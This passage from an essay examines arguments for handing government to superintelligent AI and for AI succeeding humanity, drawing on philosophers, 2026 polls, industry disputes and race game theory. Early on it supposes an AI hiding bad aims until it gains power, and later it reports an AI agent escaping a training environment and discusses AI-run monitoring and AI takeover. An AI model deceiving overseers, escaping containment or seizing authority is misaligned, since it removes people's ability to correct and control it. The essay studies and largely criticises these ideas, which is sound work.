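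Years of good conduct in office would be better evidence, because an AI with bad aims would have had many chances to act on them. This evidence would be less convincing if the AI knew it would receive permanent power on a certain date, since it would have a strong reason to wait.

People have often misjudged human leaders too, but human leaders eventually die. Spain, for example, held free elections less than two years after Francisco Franco died in 1975. An AI ruler could copy itself onto new hardware indefinitely, so people could not count on outliving it.

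### The expert and the boss

The idea that those who know best should rule is at least as old as Plato. In the *Republic*, he compared democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has studied navigation, and dismiss the only real navigator as a stargazer. Plato wanted philosophers to rule after decades of training, and he denied them private property so that they would have less reason to exploit the city. A superintelligence might know far more than Plato's philosophers and have no use for private property.

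The philosopher David Estlund named this kind of rule *epistocracy*, meaning rule by the knowledgeable, and argues against it in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He grants that political questions can have better and worse answers and that some people know the answers better than others, but he denies that their knowledge gives them a right to rule. "You might be correct," he replies to the expert, "but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, for example, but that doesn't entitle her to control his diet.

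Estlund thinks that political authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. They may also suspect that any group of experts has biases that nobody has identified yet. The same suspicion applies to an AI if a few people at one company chose how to train it. Some people would object even if the AI were unbiased and made better economic forecasts. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, told Axios in November 2026 that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

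Competence still matters in Estlund's theory, which holds that democratic decisions bind people partly because democratic procedures tend to do better than chance. Estlund also allows that someone can come under another's authority without agreeing to it. For example, if a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash, the passenger would be wrong to refuse, so refusing doesn't release him from the duty to obey. A supporter of handing decisions to AI could make the same argument about a world on the edge of catastrophe. But the flight attendant's authority ends when the rescuers arrive, so the argument supports emergency powers better than it supports a permanent ruler.

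John Stuart Mill was more sympathetic to experts and wanted to give educated people extra votes, but he rejected even a perfect despot. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagined a ruler of "superhuman mental activity" managing all the affairs of a passive people. Mill expected the people's minds to narrow because they would have no reason to think about anything beyond their private lives.

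An example in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) suggests a further loss. A friend of Zhou's, who had never raced through the video game Pokémon Blue, set a world record for a computer-assisted run after a couple of days of prompting Claude. He did so without learning the skills that such a record normally rewards. Under an AI government, a country could likewise have excellent laws that its citizens had no part in making. Whether that matters depends on whether they value self-rule for itself or only for the laws it produces.

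Supporters of handover can answer that most people hardly rule themselves today, since one vote among 150 million almost never decides an election. But citizens also sit on juries, stand for the school board and march against laws they hate, and together they can remove a government. A permanent handover would take that power from all of them at once.

### What the public wants

Teslo cannot see at what point most of humanity consents. Most Americans, at least, seem unwilling to. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten US adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers.

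A survey by Blue Rose Research addressed handover more directly. Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world* that the firm asked a representative sample of slightly more than 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies present as successes. It found that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% took a negative view of a future run by AI, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

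These answers are strong evidence that the American public has not agreed to hand decisions to AI, but weaker evidence of what people would choose after living for ten years with an AI that governed one city well. The questions were about wholesale rule by AI, so someone who rejected that might still accept an AI guardian that only prevented coups. The answers also come only from Americans, and most of humanity lives outside the United States.

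Even a large majority in favour might not justify handing decisions to AI permanently. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up. A vote for permanent handover would go further, since it would also bind those who voted against it and everyone born afterwards.

Support is probably higher among people who work on AI, though the best-known figure is a rough estimate. Parekh reports that Teslo estimates 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the AI companies hold some version of the view, with a higher share among people in core roles inside them. The estimate does not come from a survey. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks before her essay appeared and had been talking to people in and around the companies. "Some version" also includes both people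 who are resigned to handover and those who welcome it.

### The dispute over Anthropic

The argument reached a wider audience on 25 November 2026, when Axios published Mills's report. She wrote that "some employees" of Anthropic had come to agree that people will safely cede authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it, and that in many cases they ought to. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. A spokesperson for Anthropic told her that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often spoken in favour of human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

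Mills also collected remarks in which Amodei favoured or foresaw a larger role for AI. In February he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracy if its adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to humans. In an essay that year, he suggested as one possibility an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on the basis of human values. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

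Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". Castro reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions do not justify the loss of self-rule. Amodei also cited earlier essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic. Axios stood by its report.

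Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports his defence that he opposes handing governance to AI but takes a more mixed view of automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Most of the remarks in her first report fit this distinction. For example, a university that lets an AI lead a laboratory can put a professor back in charge. The economy in which AI distributes resources fits less well, because whoever decides what people receive has power over nearly everything else they do. He offered it as a possibility, though, and did not call for it.

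Whether people can take a task back from AI matters more than how large the task is. For example, Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026, and some of that work speeds up the development of the next model. If people stopped supervising the process, they could lose control over what later systems were like, even if they never handed a government over to AI. Amodei gives this as a reason to keep meaningful human supervision. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants companies to report to the government how much of this work they have automated.

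Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. One of them may be Tom Brown, a co-founder who, according to Parekh, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". But Brown could expect a handover without wanting one, and neither his forecast nor the views of some employees can show what Amodei privately believes.

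In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements, as far as he knew. The closest thing to contrary evidence he found was a 2023 company slide that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", though he doubted that the slide had full corporate approval. He also called Axios's framing uncharitable, since anyone who uses an AI coding agent already leaves some decisions to it. "Free will" was an odd name for what was at stake, because the subjects of a dictatorship still have free will even though they cannot vote the dictator out.

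Business rivalry intensified the dispute. Anthropic had gone public only the week before. Alexandr Wang of Meta had written that people should not accept a handover of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". The challenge to them is fair, but it also applies to Anthropic, because all three companies are building systems that do more and more without people.

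### Whether there is another plan

Some people accept handing decisions to AI without liking it. An employee of a leading AI company told Teslo that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. He still thought it much better than the outcome he feared most, everyone dying.

Mowshowitz uses this to challenge the critics. He agrees that handover is deeply unwanted and not a good solution. But he thinks every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI, either involves something worse or would soon fail. He thinks companies that disavow handover while building superintelligent AI are hoping that people will find a solution later with the help of wiser machines.

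Mowshowitz's main example is a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would have to stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz admires the proposal but points out that it requires a limit on how fast AI advances, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. People would also depend on the monitoring systems, so they would still be delegating a great deal to AI.

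The pressure to delegate comes partly from competition. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon observed that for decades organisations, whatever their original purpose, have done well by embracing machines, and so have handed more and more of their operations over to them.

The same pressure makes handover less stable than its supporters hope. If each great power handed its government to a different AI, the rivalry between their countries would continue between the AIs, and the more cautious ones might lose. Only a handover to a single AI, or to several that could bind one another, would end the competition, and rival states would have to agree on it while they still distrusted each other. States that could agree on that might also agree on the kind of limit Barak needs.

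Mowshowitz's challenge is therefore a stronger objection to companies that reject handover while racing to build superintelligence than to people who would rather nobody built it. Teslo told The New York Times that some of the builders would like an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

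## Whether the outcome is inevitable

AI builders who wish that someone would stop them have in effect accepted step 2 of the argument, that people will not stop developing AI before it reaches superintelligence. The "must" in Musk's conclusion depends on that step. If people could stop earlier, or build superintelligence but keep it out of most of public life, they could decline to ride along. Kurzweil is hopeful and Moravec fearful, but both assume that somebody will build machines far more capable than people, and that others will use them wherever they outperform people.

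This assumption combines three claims: engineers can build superintelligence, someone will build it, and nobody will be able to limit its use. The earlier claims can be true even if the later ones are false. American physicists spent years designing a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions, but nobody built it, partly because a 1963 treaty banned such explosions in space. Concorde did fly, but the United States banned supersonic passenger flights over land, so the plane spent most of its career crossing the Atlantic.

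Someone who finds all three claims likely may still give the combined outcome only even odds. Suppose she sees a 90% chance that engineers can build superintelligence, an 80% chance that someone will if they can, and a 70% chance that nobody will then be able to limit its use. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. AI's rapid progress in 2026 mainly supports her first estimate. Whether anyone builds superintelligence or limits its use depends on companies and governments, which all worry about what their rivals will do.

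### The race as a game

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to limit their AI or race to superintelligence. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

| | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back its AI, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races either way. So does B, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this the *prisoner's dilemma*, and people who think the race is unstoppable usually have something like it in mind.

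Inspections can change the result. Suppose inspectors have a chance *v* of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to join the race. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3*v*, which is less than 3 once *v* exceeds one third. Inspectors could therefore miss more than half of all violations, and cheating would still not be worthwhile.

Countries that expect to deal with each other again can also punish cheating later. Suppose a country that cheats gets 4 once, after which both countries race and get 1 each round, while mutual restraint would have given each of them 3 every round. Restraint then has the higher expected total if the chance of another round is always above one in three. But the first country to build superintelligence might win so decisively that its rival never gets to retaliate.

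Shared fear works differently, because it makes winning less attractive. Suppose both countries believe that a race has a 20% chance of producing an AI that escapes control, a disaster that each rates at −6 whoever caused it. Racing alone is now worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6, or 2, so neither country wants to race if it trusts the other to hold back. If the other races anyway, joining in is worth −0.4 and holding back −1.2. The right choice therefore depends on *q*, the chance that the other country will hold back. Restraint is better when

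3*q* − 1.2(1 − *q*) > 2*q* − 0.4(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must exceed about 44%.

Fear is a stronger deterrent if a second racer makes disaster more likely because both countries then skimp on safety. If the risk doubles to 40% when both race, joining in is worth −1.8, and each country does better to stay out even if it is certain that the other will race. But this only works if leaders believe in the danger. With these payoffs, a leader who puts the risk below 10% would still prefer racing alone to mutual restraint.

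### Technologies that people have limited

People have refrained from cloning human babies for almost thirty years. Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep in 1997, the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a Chinese team reported cloned monkeys in 2018. Cloning a person is therefore probably possible, though dangerous for the child. Dozens of countries forbid it, and nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. These bans require little sacrifice, because cloning offers most would-be parents nothing that ordinary fertility treatment doesn't, and no country falls behind without it.

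The rule against editing embryos in ways that later generations inherit has held less well. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China then made the practice a crime. Others did not rush to copy him. But many parents would want a safe way to spare their children a serious disease, and American start-ups have begun raising money to develop one.

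Biological weapons resemble the race between A and B more closely. States agreed to give them up in a 1972 convention that provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, as the prisoner's dilemma would predict for a ban that nobody can check. Still, no country has openly used such weapons in war since. Generals have good reason to avoid a weapon that may infect their own troops, especially if they already have nuclear bombs.

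Limits on submarine warfare collapsed. In the 1930s the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before its crew was safe. Germany broke the rule early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Obeying the rule usually meant surfacing, so the submarine lost its main advantage and was exposed to attack. Resistance to in vitro fertilisation faded for a happier reason. Many people found the procedure repugnant before the first baby conceived by it was born in 1978, but seeing healthy children and grateful parents changed their minds.

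Most of the limits that lasted were on things people could do without. Superintelligence seems more like submarines than cloning in this respect, because companies and armies could gain a lot from it. But it may be easier to detect than germ weapons. Training the largest models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors have long tracked uranium and plutonium, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 might have them in the 1970s. However, a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is running a forbidden experiment or a chatbot, and a finished model is a file that a thief can copy.

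### The silent consensus

Many people in the AI industry expect AI to surpass human intelligence and take increasing control of companies and governing bodies, according to Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI policy. He says they have stopped expecting restraint, though they don't agree that this outcome would be good. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said. Ball made the claim in a Harvard lecture in October 2026 and adapted it the next month as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which he presents as his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's. *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), in The Harvard Crimson, also reports his account.

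The writer Jasmine Sun (2026) described a similar mood in May. Most people she knew in the industry expected ordinary workers to lose their economic leverage and had no idea what to do about it. She heard this from leftists and libertarians, and from both people who want to speed AI up and people who fear it. Neither Ball nor Sun relied on a survey. But they reached similar conclusions separately, and Ball is well placed to know what his colleagues think.

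Ball "despises" the consensus and argues that its adherents have overestimated how fast AI displaces people. He said that someone who held the view five or ten years ago would probably have expected today's systems to cause much higher unemployment than they have. Tech Policy Press' *Why College Graduates and Pope Leo See Through the AI Sales Pitch* gives the smaller example of Uber, which apparently used up its AI budget for the year without a matching increase in features useful to its customers. These are good reasons to distrust the consensus on timing, but weaker evidence about where the economy is heading, since wages in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario hold up until shortly before they collapse.

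He also acknowledged that he could be wrong. If autonomous AI companies begin to beat human ones, he said, people may have to abandon "many foundational tenets of liberalism". Liberal societies let companies compete freely, own property and keep what they earn. If companies without people usually won, wealth and influence would move away from people, and a government could stop this only by restricting those freedoms. Ball would then have to choose between human primacy and some of the economic freedoms he presumably wants to keep.

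Believing that the outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. In the race with a 20% risk of disaster, two countries that trusted each other would both hold back. If someone convinced each that the other was bound to race, both would race, and each would take the result as proof that it had been right. Similarly, each engineer who joins a leading AI company because somebody will build superintelligence anyway makes it slightly more likely that somebody will.

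Such a belief can long outlast its basis, as it did with the atomic bomb. Physicists who had fled Europe urged the Allies to build a bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. By 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, but the Allies did not know this. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up, he left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

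Optimism alone would not have been safe, because a country that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result in the game. It therefore needs evidence of what the rival is doing. Ball's defiance may persuade people to look for an agreement, but the agreement would be worth keeping only if inspectors checked that both sides were complying.

### A limit relative to people

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed such an agreement in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits even if AI is perfectly aligned, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

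OpenAI proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and loosen them as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. It also proposes that companies have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that OpenAI wants the rules to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. When an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment in September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which OpenAI says it did "at a real competitive cost".

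To measure progress, OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16 would have a perplexity of 8, the same as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores a week earlier.

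Perplexity can show that one model is ahead of another, but it is a poor measure of how far either is ahead of people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse than even small language models at predicting the next piece of text, though those models could then do hardly anyone's job. OpenAI's suggestion that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do is closer to what matters, because it directly tests one part of control. However, a company eager to continue might judge its own monitoring generously.

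Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that did not. They also set no timetable. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right if each company decides when its own safeguards are good enough, but if an outside body decided, the limit would be real because a company that failed would have to stop. The proposal at least partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint that companies rejecting handover have no plan.

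In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI wrote that people around the world should democratically decide on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. More than three years later, it says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but still does not say how society would make that decision.

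Companies can slow down without waiting for an agreement. In September, Pachocki said he expected them to do so voluntarily (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, 2026). Hours before OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

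METR estimates that time horizons double every 3.6 months, which gives a rough idea of how far a company would fall behind by pausing. A rival that kept working through those six weeks would extend its models' horizon by about 30%, a lead Anthropic could hope to make up. If Anthropic paused for two years while its rival continued at the same rate, the rival's horizon would grow a hundredfold. A short delay is therefore little evidence that a company would accept a long one by itself, and the size of the two-year gap shows why Altman and Amodei both want rules for everyone.

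### The pace of organisations

Some researchers think the debate pays too much attention to what AI can do and too little to what happens when organisations try to use it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They call the opposite view, that superintelligence will overcome everything that slows its effects, *technological determinism*. They find this view among AI chief executives and also among some of the industry's strongest critics, who therefore focus on slowing AI's progress.

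Kapoor and his co-authors use medicine as an example. Determinists expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases rapidly. Sceptics answer that AI may find new drugs faster but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and his co-authors agree with the sceptics about the delay but want to know whether better institutions could shorten it safely. They warn against protecting existing professions and procedures for their own sake.

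*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out an earlier version of Narayanan and Kapoor's position. It compares AI to electricity and the internet instead of to a separate species. The history of electricity supports their view on timing. American factories took about forty years to get most of the benefit from electric motors, because owners first had to rebuild their plants around the motors. But the owners did rebuild, so this history is less reassuring about the result.

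Clinical trials are better evidence that people can limit a technology's use. A drug company could make a fortune by skipping them, and competition in the industry is fierce, but regulators won't let anyone sell an untested drug. Every company has to wait, so none loses to its rivals by doing so. A law requiring human directors or human judges could work the same way within one country, whatever machines were capable of.

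Kapoor and his colleagues also doubt that AI is close to conducting open-ended research without people. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve. This is sensible because METR found the gap on judgment tasks narrowing within a year.

### Whether competition breaks every limit

An established bank may need twenty years to reorganise around AI, but a new bank can avoid that delay by starting with few employees. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this kind of competition will gradually disempower people, and they expect the companies that benefit to lobby against any limits. The selection among machines that Hendrycks describes would add to the competitive pressure.

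An agreement also becomes harder to keep as more parties join the race. Suppose that ten companies and governments can build superintelligence, and that each has a 95% chance of respecting a limit in any given year. The chance that all ten respect it is about 60% for one year (0.95^10) and about 0.6% for ten years. With two parties, the chances would be about 90% and 36%. Restricting the supply of advanced chips could therefore help an agreement last by keeping the number of parties small.

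But people break laws every day without making those laws useless. He Jiankui broke the rule on embryos, and China responded by strengthening it. His violation did not force anyone else to edit embryos, whereas a single uncontrollable superintelligence might end everyone else's choices. The pessimistic calculation matters most if the first violator gains an unbeatable lead before anyone can respond. If capability spreads more gradually, governments would have time to find violators and shut down their data centres. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to be widely available anyway, so they want society to invest in resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage when someone misuses AI or a system goes wrong.

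## AI as humanity's heir

Most people who doubt that anyone will limit AI regard the replacement of humanity as the worst possible outcome, but a minority think it could be a good one. In their view, humanity would continue through AI, as a family carries on after the grandparents have died. *Succession* is the replacement of humanity by AI regarded as its rightful or acceptable heir. *Alignment and succession*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, distinguishes two versions. In the first, AI takes over control of society from living people. In the second, AI systems become the only beings left whose experiences give the world any value, and successionists hold that such a world could be better than this one.

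### Mind children

The image of AI as offspring comes mostly from Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that people pass on both their genes and their culture, which they store in brains, libraries and computers. So far culture has needed human bodies to sustain it. Once machines can repair, copy and improve themselves, he argued, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA "will find itself out of a job". Moravec wrote that the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he did not consider this oblivion.

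Moravec could accept AI as humanity's heir because he valued culture over biology. When someone dies, her genes may survive in her children, but much of what she learned is lost, and machines could preserve it. Leithauser's 1989 review in The New Yorker took its title, *No Loyalty to DNA*, from a remark of Moravec's. He also wanted to save what other species had learned, by transferring the minds of elephants and dolphins and recording the DNA of simpler creatures. The heir would then be a synthesis of all life in the solar system.

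Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expected in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) that people would replace failing organs and then parts of the brain, until nothing biological remained. People would then have turned themselves into machines, so he saw little point in asking whether machines would replace "us". Their minds might run a million times faster than a brain, so half a minute would seem like a year. He answered the question in his title, "Yes, but they will be our children." He added that people owe their minds to every creature that took part in the struggle of evolution, and should not let all that effort go to waste.

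Minsky's answer treats two kinds of heir as one by calling both "mind children". A woman who replaces her brain piece by piece has at least some claim to be the same person at the end, but a robot built in a factory with no human past does not. Minsky also found that few people shared his ambitions. When he presented his ideas to several audiences, at least three quarters of his listeners seemed to feel that human lives were already too long.

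### Reasons to welcome an heir

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is known for breakthroughs in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued in four steps that succession is inevitable. First, no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that either AI or technologically augmented humans will take over.

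Pinker and Luuk give reasons to doubt the last step. Even if Sutton is right about all four, he has shown only that succession will happen, and inevitability doesn't make succession desirable any more than it makes death desirable.

Sutton therefore offers separate reasons for welcoming succession. He sees it as the latest great transition in the history of the universe, after dust formed stars, stars formed planets, and planets gave rise to life. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he urges people to embrace the change "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Living things, he argues, are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents can have an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Designed minds would know how minds work and could design better ones. The AI systems of 2026 fit this description poorly, because engineers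 train them instead of designing them part by part and still cannot explain most of their decisions. In this respect, the systems are more like children than his theory implies.

Patel agreed that succession was coming but not that people should feel comfortable about it. He pointed out that Nazis were human, and nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them because they were kin. He suggested treating AI as good parents treat their children, making sure that they grow up honest and refuse to do harm without planning their careers. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone shares. He also warned against feeling entitled to control the future, since most people have little influence over it now. But he agreed that change should be voluntary. This is a large concession, because succession that will happen whatever people want isn't voluntary, and if it needs their consent, the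 American surveys on handover suggest that it could not go ahead any time soon.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, sets a higher standard for the heir. He interviews scientists about which minds would "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity", his phrase in *Joscha Bach*, and calls such a mind a *worthy successor*. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium he organised on the idea. When the former congressman Brad Carson argued there that AI should remain a tool, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

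It is harder to say what would make a successor worthy. Faggella calls the quality that counts "potentia", which Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes to mean something like the spark of life. Shapiro, who used to hold similar views, reports that Faggella thinks people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* reads Faggella more mildly, as asking what kind of process should shape the future without assuming that AI will replace people.

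The essayist Ginevra Davis is less sure that people have any say. In *The Silicon Man*, published in Arena Magazine in March 2026, she discusses Musk's description of humanity as a bootloader. She points out that a computer does not necessarily delete its bootloader after starting up, but the program has nothing more to do, so any remaining humans would rightly feel marginalised. She still thinks that being a bootloader need not be bad, because people do the same for one another all the time, as the immigrants who came to Ellis Island did for their children. Her comparison also suggests that in a good succession people would choose to make way and could live alongside their successors, since the immigrants chose to go and many of them lived for decades among their children.

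### What an heir would need to have

These writers differ in detail, but most of them rely on something like the following argument.

1. What makes a world valuable is the complexity, intelligence or consciousness in it, whichever species has it.
2. Machines could have far more of it than people.
3. So nothing of value is lost if machines replace people.

Complexity is the easiest of these qualities to define and the least plausible. One standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that would print a given text. Five million characters of Shakespeare, stored at eight bits each, take up 40 million bits. English carries only about one bit of information per character, so a very good program could reproduce the plays from about five million bits. A file of 40 million coin tosses has no pattern and needs the full 40 million. If value were complexity, the coin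 tosses would be worth eight times as much as the plays. *Alignment and succession* raises similar objections to entropy, which is greatest when everything has dispersed into gas, and to its opposite, which is greatest when everything is frozen still.

In the same essay, someone offers to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones that are greener and livelier than the originals. A person who loves forests would refuse, even if she could not list everything that was missing. A commenter replied that the example works only because plastic is a bad replacement. Loggers have cut 96% of the old-growth redwood forest on the American West Coast, and a wood with such trees restored would be better than many of today's. It would, but people can judge that only by the standards that make them care about forests in the first place. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, finds a related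 difficulty in the claim that posthumans would be better than humans. The claim needs standards of value that are in some way universal, and he concludes that the attempt to supply them fails.

Intelligence is also a poor candidate for what gives lives their value, because a chess champion would then matter more than a toddler, and few successionists would want to defend that conclusion.

### Whether anyone would be there

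Consciousness is a more promising condition, because it is hard to see how anything could be good or bad for a being that has no experiences. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society of economic and technological marvels with nobody there to benefit, and called it "a Disneyland without children". The cosmologist Martin Rees seems to accept the condition. In *Martin Rees*, Faggella sums up Rees's view as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

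Minsky had no patience with the question of whether machines could be conscious. He thought that philosophers who denied consciousness to machines were assuming a "magical spark that has no detectable properties". He wrote that anyone who saw a machine get itself unstuck by trying one way of thinking after another would certainly think it was conscious. People may react that way, but audiences also feel that a well-handled puppet is frightened, so their reaction wouldn't show that the machine is conscious.

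Leithauser pointed out a similar shortcut in Moravec's argument. Moravec proposed using the label "pain" for any message that warns a robot of trouble and tends to interrupt what it is doing. He then dropped the quotation marks and wrote as though robots could feel pain. Nobody thinks a lift feels pain when a signal stops its doors from closing on a passenger, though that signal also fits his definition.

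In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues checked AI systems for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a shared workspace that makes information available to many parts of a mind. Assuming that the right computations are enough for consciousness, they found no strong candidate among the systems of the time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. AI has changed a great deal since. *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Carolina Sanz de la Fuente* reports Pope Leo XIV's view that AI has no feelings and undergoes no experiences. Asking AI systems whether they are conscious would settle little, because they learn to talk about feelings from the writings of people who have them.

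A successionist might answer that even a small chance of creating a conscious machine civilisation justifies replacing humanity. If such a civilisation would be worth a million times as much as humanity's future, replacement has the higher expected value once the chance of consciousness exceeds one in a million. But the same arithmetic is a better argument for waiting. Suppose that the civilisation could last a billion years, and that people first spend a thousand years finding out whether machines can be conscious. The delay would forfeit a millionth of the civilisation's value. If it raises the chance of a conscious heir from 50% to 51%, the expected gain is about 20,000 times the expected loss.

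Consciousness would not be enough either. Hens in battery cages are probably conscious, and a galaxy full of beings that miserable would be worse than an empty one.

### Whether AI would be a child

AI models inherit something from humanity, because they learn from the books, letters and arguments that people have written. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson builds on this kind of descent by comparing AIs to people who settle in space. The settlers and the people who stay on Earth would all be descendants of people alive now, so he thinks evolution gives nobody today a general reason to be hostile to either branch. He argues that AIs are also our descendants, expanding into the space of possible minds. But Hanson allows an exception for anyone who expects their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. With AI, that exception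 applies to nearly everyone, because nobody's grandchildren will be suited to compete with superintelligence.

Nina Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, contrasts human evolution from chimps with an imaginary history in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. They might owe the chimps a great deal, but they would not be the chimps' descendants. She thinks AI successors would have much the same relation to people.

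Being someone's child can't depend only on genes, since adopted children are children. But parents and an adopted child live together, look after each other and come to love each other. A burglar who stole a family's diaries might know more about the family than its own children do, but he still wouldn't belong to it. An AI that grew up among people and cared what happened to them would have a better claim to be humanity's heir, though it would also be unlikely to want people gone. Sutton thinks people can choose whether to regard AI as their offspring, but that choice won't make it care about them.

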